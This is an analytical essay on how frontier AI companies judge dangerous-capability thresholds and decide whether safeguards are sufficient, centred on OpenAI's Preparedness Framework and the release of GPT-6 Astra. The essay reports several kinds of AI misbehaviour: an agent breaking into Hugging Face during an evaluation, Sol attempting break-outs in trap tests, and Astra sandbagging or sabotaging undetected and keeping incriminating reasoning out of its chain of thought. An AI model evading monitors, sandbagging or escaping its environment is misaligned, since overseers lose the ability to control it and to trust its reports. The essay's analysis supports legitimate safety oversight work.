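*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in an actual laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The researchers gave them goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, and left them to work out the methods and choose the materials.

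The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers registered this measure in advance, and the staff assessing the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke the laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

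Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled results from all five tasks in a further analysis after the fact. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, although under their statistical model the probability of some benefit was about 85%.

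Someone who thinks companies exaggerate the danger can cite this trial with good reason. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were among the best available, and ran without safety classifiers. They had done very well on biology benchmarks, but they made no measurable difference to the result that matters most, and they often gave users incorrect DNA sequences and the wrong reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The interval also makes an effect much larger than 2.6-fold unlikely for a typical task.

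Someone who thinks the danger is real can also cite the trial. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Actual rates were so low that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group's steady advantage on intermediate steps suggests that some of its members might have finished with more time. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. The models are now more than a year old. They included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the later weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

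Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up equipment, which made their work easier than a terrorist's, but they could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions, which made it harder. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Its involvement is unlikely to have affected the main result, because the trial was registered in advance and the assessment was blinded.

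The trial is weak evidence either way on whether mid-2025 models had crossed a company's threshold, though much depends on what the company means by "significant" help. The trial is strong evidence against a crossing if the company means a tenfold improvement on each task, but it cannot settle the question if the company means a doubling, because a doubling lies inside the interval.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

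When evidence is this ambiguous, the consequences of declaring that a threshold has been crossed can influence the judgement. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing its higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI explains that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached them, which could create a misleading picture of the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, has said he thought such a declaration could have badly damaged the company with little visible benefit to the public. He felt pressure to conclude either that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

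This pressure can matter even when everyone is honest. Staff can ask for one more test after a worrying result but not after a reassuring one, or give more weight to a model's remaining weaknesses than to those it has overcome. An outsider who sees only the final judgement would have trouble detecting either.

An exception for competitive pressure does not remove the incentive to understate risk. GovAI notes that if Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and then used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to existing risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic instead made the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed milder. This should make an honest declaration easier, and GovAI on balance prefers it to promises the company would not keep. But milder consequences also restrain the company less, and it still largely decides for itself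 whether it has crossed a threshold.

The best reply to the worry about incentives is that companies have made precautionary declarations. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the model fell below the threshold. The novice trial began a month later and did not show whether the precaution had been necessary. Nine months after Anthropic's decision, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI announced extra safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached its High threshold for biology, and it made its announcement about Astra in August 2026.

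These cases show that companies do not always act on the incentive. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a declaration required it to halt a valuable model with no adequate safeguard in sight. Anthropic and OpenAI both had safeguards they could add while continuing to develop the models. Astra comes closest to this harder test, since Critical is OpenAI's highest threshold and the company paused some of its own work before it was certain.

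### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's judgement about its AI research threshold changed within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A company can cross this threshold if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. On 22 September, in the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that the model was still far from being able to replace its research staff. On 10 November, it disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had crossed the threshold.

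In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus. In the November version, Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a system card published the day before, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

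There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when staff built the model, and a company that waits for them may decide too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. According to Zinner, the prospectus names no future models and gives no size or date for the speed-up Anthropic expects.

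The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model informally estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. The difference between that figure and 1.9 illustrates why Anthropic defined its threshold by the pace of progress and not by productivity.

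The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so this estimate alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that attribution is uncertain too. The trend must also seem likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic's earlier assessments had also been close to the threshold. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic estimated in its August report that the acceleration was less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July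 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that these models had not crossed the threshold.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and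 help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since faster rivals could increase the risk METR was studying, but the public still has to rely on METR's word and Anthropic's.

The determination fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will find it easier to declare a crossing once doing so no longer forces it to pause. But other factors could also explain it. METR had published its findings five days earlier, progress had sped up, and a company selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose what it knows.

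Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the security, logging and review measures described above, along with systematic alignment assessments and better internal testing of its safeguards. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications". Separately, Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved dozens of staff to security and monitoring work. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and denied that any safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. His reported explanation does not mention the threshold.

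## How safeguards are judged sufficient, and who decides

Once a company accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, it still has to decide whether the model's safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The hardest case for that test so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

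### What "sufficiently minimize" means

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways a particular release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the result that counts as a pass. They put their findings in a Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations of the evidence.

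OpenAI's framework sets out the kinds of argument staff can make that safeguards are sufficient. For a malicious user, they can argue that the model will refuse to help however the request is phrased, that monitors will catch the user before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model acting by itself, they can argue that it lacks the ability to do so, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it has no access to the means of doing harm. Staff must make at least one such argument for every plausible route to severe harm that OpenAI knows about.

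Before April 2025, OpenAI checked safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses a test's plain questions gets a low score, even if a skilled user could still get the answers out of it. Assessing each safeguard separately is an improvement.

The framework lacks a public pass mark. It suggests measures such as how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its refusal training), or how many accounts a test attacker can open without detection, but gives no figures for them. OpenAI adds that these are illustrations, not a checklist. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the new version had stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the document clearly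 better than its predecessor, but objected that the safeguard sections generally set no level of assurance and so did not commit OpenAI to much. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI became more specific about the kind of evidence it wants without specifying how strong that evidence must be.

Halden, the hypothetical developer, had safeguards that cut a malicious graduate's chance of success from 2% to 0.2%. Halden could call 0.2% sufficient, and a more cautious company with identical results could call it insufficient, without either misreading OpenAI's standard.

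A fixed limit on how often safeguards can fail would also have problems. A 5% failure rate is more dangerous in a model that can break into a power grid than in one that can explain a known software flaw, and attackers change their methods after each fix. Some judgement is unavoidable, but when a standard relies on it this heavily, how strict the standard is depends on the people who apply it.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

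OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose.

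The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf. The same person appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says is meant to prevent a "filibuster". Preventing a committee from blocking a decision by never reaching one is reasonable, but the power is not limited to emergencies or deadlocks, and the framework already has a separate fast track for urgent risks.

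Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". However, the framework does not require the committee to approve a release in advance, so the board might reverse a decision only after customers already had the model.

Employees have a smaller role. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations.

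At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's policy, while OpenAI's advisers only make recommendations. This difference could matter if Anthropic's two executives disagreed, but neither company gives an outsider a vote. One argument for leaving the decision to executives is that they know the model best, and another is that a single decision-maker cannot blame a committee for a bad release. But executives also answer for revenue lost to a delay, and the people a mistake would harm have no say.

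The advisers' judgement depends on the staff who produce the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable released model at the time, as High. OpenAI confined work on Astra to isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted the model's weights. Automated monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, and alerted security staff who could interrupt the model.

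After a different model broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its training systems. The pause therefore cannot be attributed to the Critical threshold alone. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, a significant number of Astra and cyber research jobs were still on hold in mid-August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that Astra work would resume only once staff had fully moved it to the new security controls. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

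By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

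Experts then tried Astra on well-defended software. It built one chain of attacks that took over a computer when its browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. These results are much closer to the Critical definition than a benchmark score is, but the definition also requires success across "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes only a few.

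In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It published the full system card on 3 September, the day it released the model, so outsiders could not examine the detailed evidence beforehand. OpenAI did not say in the announcement, or in the safety overview released with the model, what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the board committee had reviewed the decision.

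According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the widely available version of Astra reviews code for security problems and fixes them, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack for a flaw. A small group of testers received fuller access first, and OpenAI plans to extend it to other defenders through its Daybreak programme. These limits reduce the number of people who can openly ask for dangerous work, but the public version retains the ability to do it, so a user who gets past its refusals and the surrounding classifiers could still use some of that ability.

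It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule for development. The framework requires it to halt work on a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says it paused parts of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the required specification, or that the rule did not apply until it confirmed the rating on 1 September. The second argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its governance document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

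The stricter controls may well have achieved the purpose of the halt, but an outsider cannot confirm this from the framework, because its example safeguards and required security practices are for High models. OpenAI had published no Critical standard to compare its precautions with.

### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI needed to show that malicious people could not use Astra for severe cyberattacks and that Astra would not carry out such attacks unprompted. Its headline result on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky, and said it would keep looking for new jailbreaks after release.

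To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI examined what Astra did after an automated reviewer had blocked one of its actions. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation during which agents had attacked Hugging Face, to see whether a model would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra in none.

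These results are encouraging, but a test modelled on the last accident is weak evidence about future accidents. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the trap test related to Astra's training and to caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This test is broader than the traps, but the count depends on what the monitors can detect, and OpenAI's most serious admission about Astra concerns its monitors.

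OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When researchers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and took this as a reason to think it could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

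OpenAI argues that Astra's alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. Astra evaded the monitors largely when researchers told it to, and it broke security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This argument is reasonable if Astra is well aligned, but if it is not, monitoring is one of the few protections left, and Astra's ability to evade it matters most. The evidence of good alignment also comes partly from tests that Astra may recognise as tests, as OpenAI notes.

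Under the framework, if OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI has responded by monitoring Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, and by automatically stopping activity that looks unauthorised. Whether these measures are sufficient is again a matter of judgement, with no published standard to meet.

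### How much the refusal rate reduces risk

Sol refuses 59% of forbidden requests and Astra refuses 91.5%, so the share answered falls from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. The risk may not fall by as much, because a more capable model can do more harm with each request it answers.

A simple way to write the expected harm from misuse is:

expected harm = number of harmful requests × share let through × average harm per request let through

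If both models receive the same number of harmful requests, Astra is less risky than Sol only if its average harm per answered request is less than 4.8 times Sol's. If it is three times Sol's, the expected harm falls by 38%. If it is ten times Sol's, the expected harm roughly doubles despite the much better refusal rate. Attackers may also prefer the more capable model. If Astra received twice as many harmful requests and each answered request did two and a half times the harm, that would be enough to cancel the benefit of the better refusal rate.

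OpenAI's announcement contains no estimate of the harm per request. The company's definitions give some reason to expect a large increase for the worst attacks, since a High model adds to existing dangers while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. But most malicious requests are probably for more ordinary help, such as adapting a known attack, and Astra may add much less there, so the average could be above or below 4.8.

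The improvement also depends on how an attacker works. The figures below assume that attempts succeed or fail independently of one another.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success with Sol | Chance of success with Astra | Sol's chance divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one request | 41% | 8.5% | 4.8 |
| Makes ten attempts and needs one answer | 99.5% | 59% | 1.7 |
| Needs answers to three separate requests, with one attempt at each | 6.9% | 0.06% | 112 |

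Retrying an attack removes most of Astra's advantage, but making the attack more complicated increases it if the attacker cannot retry. Real attackers can usually do some of both. Refusals therefore protect much more if OpenAI notices repeated attempts and closes the account, which is one reason to judge the safeguards together.

The 91.5% figure doesn't account for those other safeguards, because OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in normal use. If classifiers caught nine in ten harmful answers from both models, the share getting through would drop to 4.1% for Sol and 0.85% for Astra, and the ratio would still be 4.8. But the classifiers might not work equally well on both, since the jailbreaks that still work on Astra could be the most sophisticated ones. If classifiers caught nine in ten of Sol's harmful answers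 but only half of Astra's, about 4% would get through for each model, and there would be almost no improvement. If OpenAI's newer classifiers are better, the real improvement could instead be more than 4.8-fold.

The test requests may also differ from real ones. OpenAI says only that the 91.5% comes from its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations. The system card describes a similar fixed set of prompts, which attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the older models' low scores on that set are expected and do not represent their performance in ordinary use. If the 59% comes from prompts like these, it understates Sol's usual performance and exaggerates Astra's improvement. But half the prompts in the card's set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra's high score there probably reflects more than memorised attacks.

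OpenAI's standard is that safeguards minimise the risk sufficiently. Even if a model clearly posed less risk than Sol, the remaining risk could still be too high to meet that standard.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework permits rather than what OpenAI appears to promise in it. They used a method from research on "affordances", the actions an object makes easier or harder for particular people. For example, a car with a seat-belt alarm "requests" that the driver buckle up, while a car that will not start without the belt "demands" it.

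Their scale runs from "allows", the weakest, through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands", which nobody can work around. They applied it to the framework's provisions for OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. To see which dangers the framework covers, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories.

The paper finds that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and demands evaluation of none. It also finds that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if competitors have done so.

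The finding about coverage arises partly because the catalogue includes unfair discrimination and environmental damage. As Coggins and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI wrote the framework for sudden, extreme harms, and the company tests for some of the others elsewhere. Their more telling examples are lethal autonomous weapons and powerful conventional explosives, which are the kind of danger the framework does address, yet it doesn't require an evaluation of whether a model could help develop them.

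The claim that the framework requires nothing rests partly on the fact that it is physically only a PDF file. The same is true of any company policy, however strict, so this fact cannot distinguish a strong framework from a weak one. A better reason is that the chief executive controls appointments and resources and can bypass the advisers, so nobody below the board can insist on an evaluation.

"Encourages" is the hardest of the researchers' claims to defend, and "allows" would be more accurate on their own scale. Their main evidence is that OpenAI removed the labels "low" and "medium" from the framework, explaining that these levels had played no practical part in its work. They add that OpenAI had released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. But the previous version of the framework already permitted this, since it ruled out release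 only above medium risk, as Fortune noted. Removing the label in 2025 therefore gave OpenAI no new permission to release medium-risk models and no new reason to do so.

OpenAI's best reply is that a model below its High threshold is not dangerous enough to need special safeguards. It said in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If the High threshold is set correctly, releasing a model below it is not careless.

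The researchers' strongest argument is that permission is enough for a company under commercial pressure to release a model. Once a model tests below High, the advisers may recommend no further action, and the staff who want to release it face no further obstacle. By removing the middle label, OpenAI also dropped a simple public warning that a model was partway to the threshold, though it still promises to publish its capability results. This supports a narrower complaint, that the framework makes release the default for every model below High. How much that matters depends on whether the High threshold is set low enough to catch dangerous models.

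The finding about the chief executive is the strongest because it follows directly from the rules on who decides, but it needs a qualification. A chief executive who released a High model while believing that its safeguards were inadequate would violate the framework. However, the chief executive also decides whether the safeguards are adequate, so an honest but overconfident one could release a dangerous model without breaking any rule. Coggins and colleagues also say that the chief executive co-leads the board committee, which would weaken the only check above him. Their source is the announcement of the committee's creation in 2024, so it is poor evidence of who leads it now.

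Their study covers one document and leaves out its legal context. OpenAI's governance document, written for legal compliance, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. It also says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. These terms are firmer than those of a purely voluntary policy because a regulator may be able to enforce them. But for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, the document refers to the decision rules in the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides.

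### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra, and then rated and released the model under the old version. It does not appear to have published the new one. OpenAI had not promised an early update, but one would have been the natural place to define the missing Critical standard.

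The changes OpenAI has described include adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and using more computing power to study how its models reason and act, according to Free Press Journal. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. These changes leave open how the new framework will define sufficient safeguards and whether anybody will be able to stop the chief executive.

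The fullest account so far is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. The company also requires safety cases, and says it has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

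Reviewing a model at each stage fixes a weakness of the older approach, which focused on the decision to release. A model can do damage during training, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The advisers' role is less clear. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. Only the new framework can settle whether this is loose wording in a blog post or means that some decisions will no longer go to the group.

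OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed a test for the whole industry. They want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. For the first level, they suggest criteria based on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI has not said who would enforce the test. It would be more specific than "sufficiently minimize", and difficult to pass for models like Astra, which OpenAI released knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

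## Comparing a model's risk with the risk that already exists

A company that doubts its safeguards are good enough can still argue for releasing a model on the grounds that the danger already exists. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds. Comparisons with competitors have been central to Anthropic's policy since February 2026, and OpenAI's framework also allows them. Marginal risk is sometimes a good reason to release a model, but relying on it can also let the total danger rise a long way without any single release looking much worse than the one before.

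### When the argument is sound

Marginal risk became a common idea in 2023 and 2024, when people were arguing over whether companies should release models openly, with weights anyone could download. Critics pointed out that such models would answer questions about dangerous pathogens. Defenders replied that textbooks and search engines answered many of the same questions, so an alarming answer proved little until somebody compared it, as uplift studies do, with what a person could find without the model.

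The defenders' logic is correct but incomplete. If a malicious graduate could do just as well with a search engine as with Halden's model Larch, withholding Larch would protect nobody and would deprive honest users of a useful tool. If the graduate would switch to the rival's slightly weaker model, withholding Larch would lower the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points, the difference between the two models.

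But the rival's model is only a substitute if the graduate can afford it and get past its safeguards just as easily. It also has to stay available. If the rival fixes or withdraws its model next month, Halden's calculation is out of date, but Larch is still on sale. An openly released model is a more stable baseline, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. For the same reason, a company that publishes the weights of a more dangerous model raises the baseline permanently.

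A new model can still add risk when equally dangerous models are already available, because it gives an attacker another set of safeguards to try. Suppose ten companies sell equally dangerous models, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each company's safeguards. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 65% chance of getting past at least one company's safeguards. With nine companies, the chance would be about 61%. The tenth company therefore adds about four percentage points, compared with the ten it would add if it were the only one.

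The argument has a deeper problem when several companies use it at once. Suppose Halden and its rival each sell a model that gives the graduate a 2% chance of success, compared with 0.5% with a search engine, and that the graduate will use only one of them. Halden says that withdrawing Larch would change nothing, because the graduate would use the rival's model. The rival says the same about its model, because the graduate would use Larch. Both are right, yet together they have raised the chance by 1.5 percentage points, and neither company's marginal risk includes any of that increase. Marginal risk can therefore measure what one company's decision would change, but it is a poor basis for a rule that every company follows.

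### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets any company release a model that raises risk by no more than 10% over the models then available. The first release may raise risk to 1.1 times its starting level, the second to 1.21 times, and the nth to 1.1^n times. After ten releases the permitted risk is 2.6 times the starting level, and after twenty it is 6.7 times, even though every company has obeyed the rule. If four companies each released a model every two months, the first ten releases would take five months.

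If the baseline were fixed at the risk level of a chosen year's models, the tenth release would have the same limit as the first, 10% above that level.

A moving baseline permits this growth but does not cause it, since companies may stay well below the limit or improve their safeguards. However, nobody could enforce a 10% limit with current tests. The trial with 153 novices could not rule out that AI had doubled their chance of success on a typical task, so a 10% difference between two models would be far too small to detect.

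Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed baseline, such as the best models of 2023. A model released in 2027 that could replace scarce weapons specialists would therefore cross the threshold even if the models of 2026 could already do so. OpenAI's lower biological threshold works the same way, with a baseline of 2021.

A fixed baseline becomes less informative once every new model exceeds the 2023 level. The threshold then shows that the danger exists, but not whether withholding a particular model would reduce it. If somebody had already published the weights of a model that could replace the specialists, withholding Larch might achieve very little. A company therefore needs a current comparison to see what its own decision can change. It also needs the fixed one to see how far the danger has risen, because the danger could otherwise build up unnoticed.

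### The clauses on rivals and earlier models

OpenAI uses a baseline from a fixed year to decide whether a model has crossed its lower biological threshold, but it considers competitors' current models when it judges the safeguards. Its framework tells the Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not specify how much weight this should have.

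A separate clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune reported criticism of the clause in April 2025 and quoted OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements", but the full conditions make the clause much narrower than the quotation suggests.

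They still leave room for a large change. Suppose Halden adopts the same clause. Its safeguards stop nine in ten attempts, which leaves a 0.2% chance of success with Larch. The rival's safeguards stop only half, which cuts the chance of success with its model from 1.7% to 0.85%. Halden could relax its safeguards until they stopped only six in ten attempts. The chance of success with Larch would then be 0.8%, four times what it was, and Halden's safeguards would still be stricter than the rival's.

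Whether this meaningfully increases the overall risk depends on the attacker. Someone who uses only one model would choose the rival's both before and after the change, so their chance stays at 0.85%. If someone tries both models and the chances are independent, their overall chance rises from about 1.05% to 1.64%. Halden would decide for itself which kind of attacker to worry about, as OpenAI would under its own clause. The minimum also depends on the rival's safeguards, so if the rival relaxed them further, Halden could relax its own too.

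OpenAI has to meet these conditions only if it invokes the clause. If its advisers consider rivals' models when making their ordinary judgement that the safeguards are sufficient, the framework requires no special announcement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It has since announced a rewrite of the framework but has not said whether it will keep the clause.

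Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, makes the comparison part of its threshold, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. On the plain meaning of that word, the order of release can matter more than the danger. If Halden and its rival develop equally dangerous models, the first one released may be unique, but the second is not. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for which dangers to track. But OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline, so a rival's recent model does not stop a risk from counting as new.

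The European Union's Code of Practice uses comparison more safely. It reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has grounds to consider acceptable. For example, the company may not need an independent outside evaluation. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. A model that was clearly 10% more dangerous would not qualify. The company must also know the reference model well, so the reference model will usually be one of its own. This prevents a careless rival from lowering the standard, though quick benchmarks could still miss an important difference.

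### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's policy has always made some allowance for reckless rivals, and GovAI describes how that allowance grew. In 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version extended this to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in the two-part *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes the policy's reason, that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". If Anthropic used the exception, it was supposed to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

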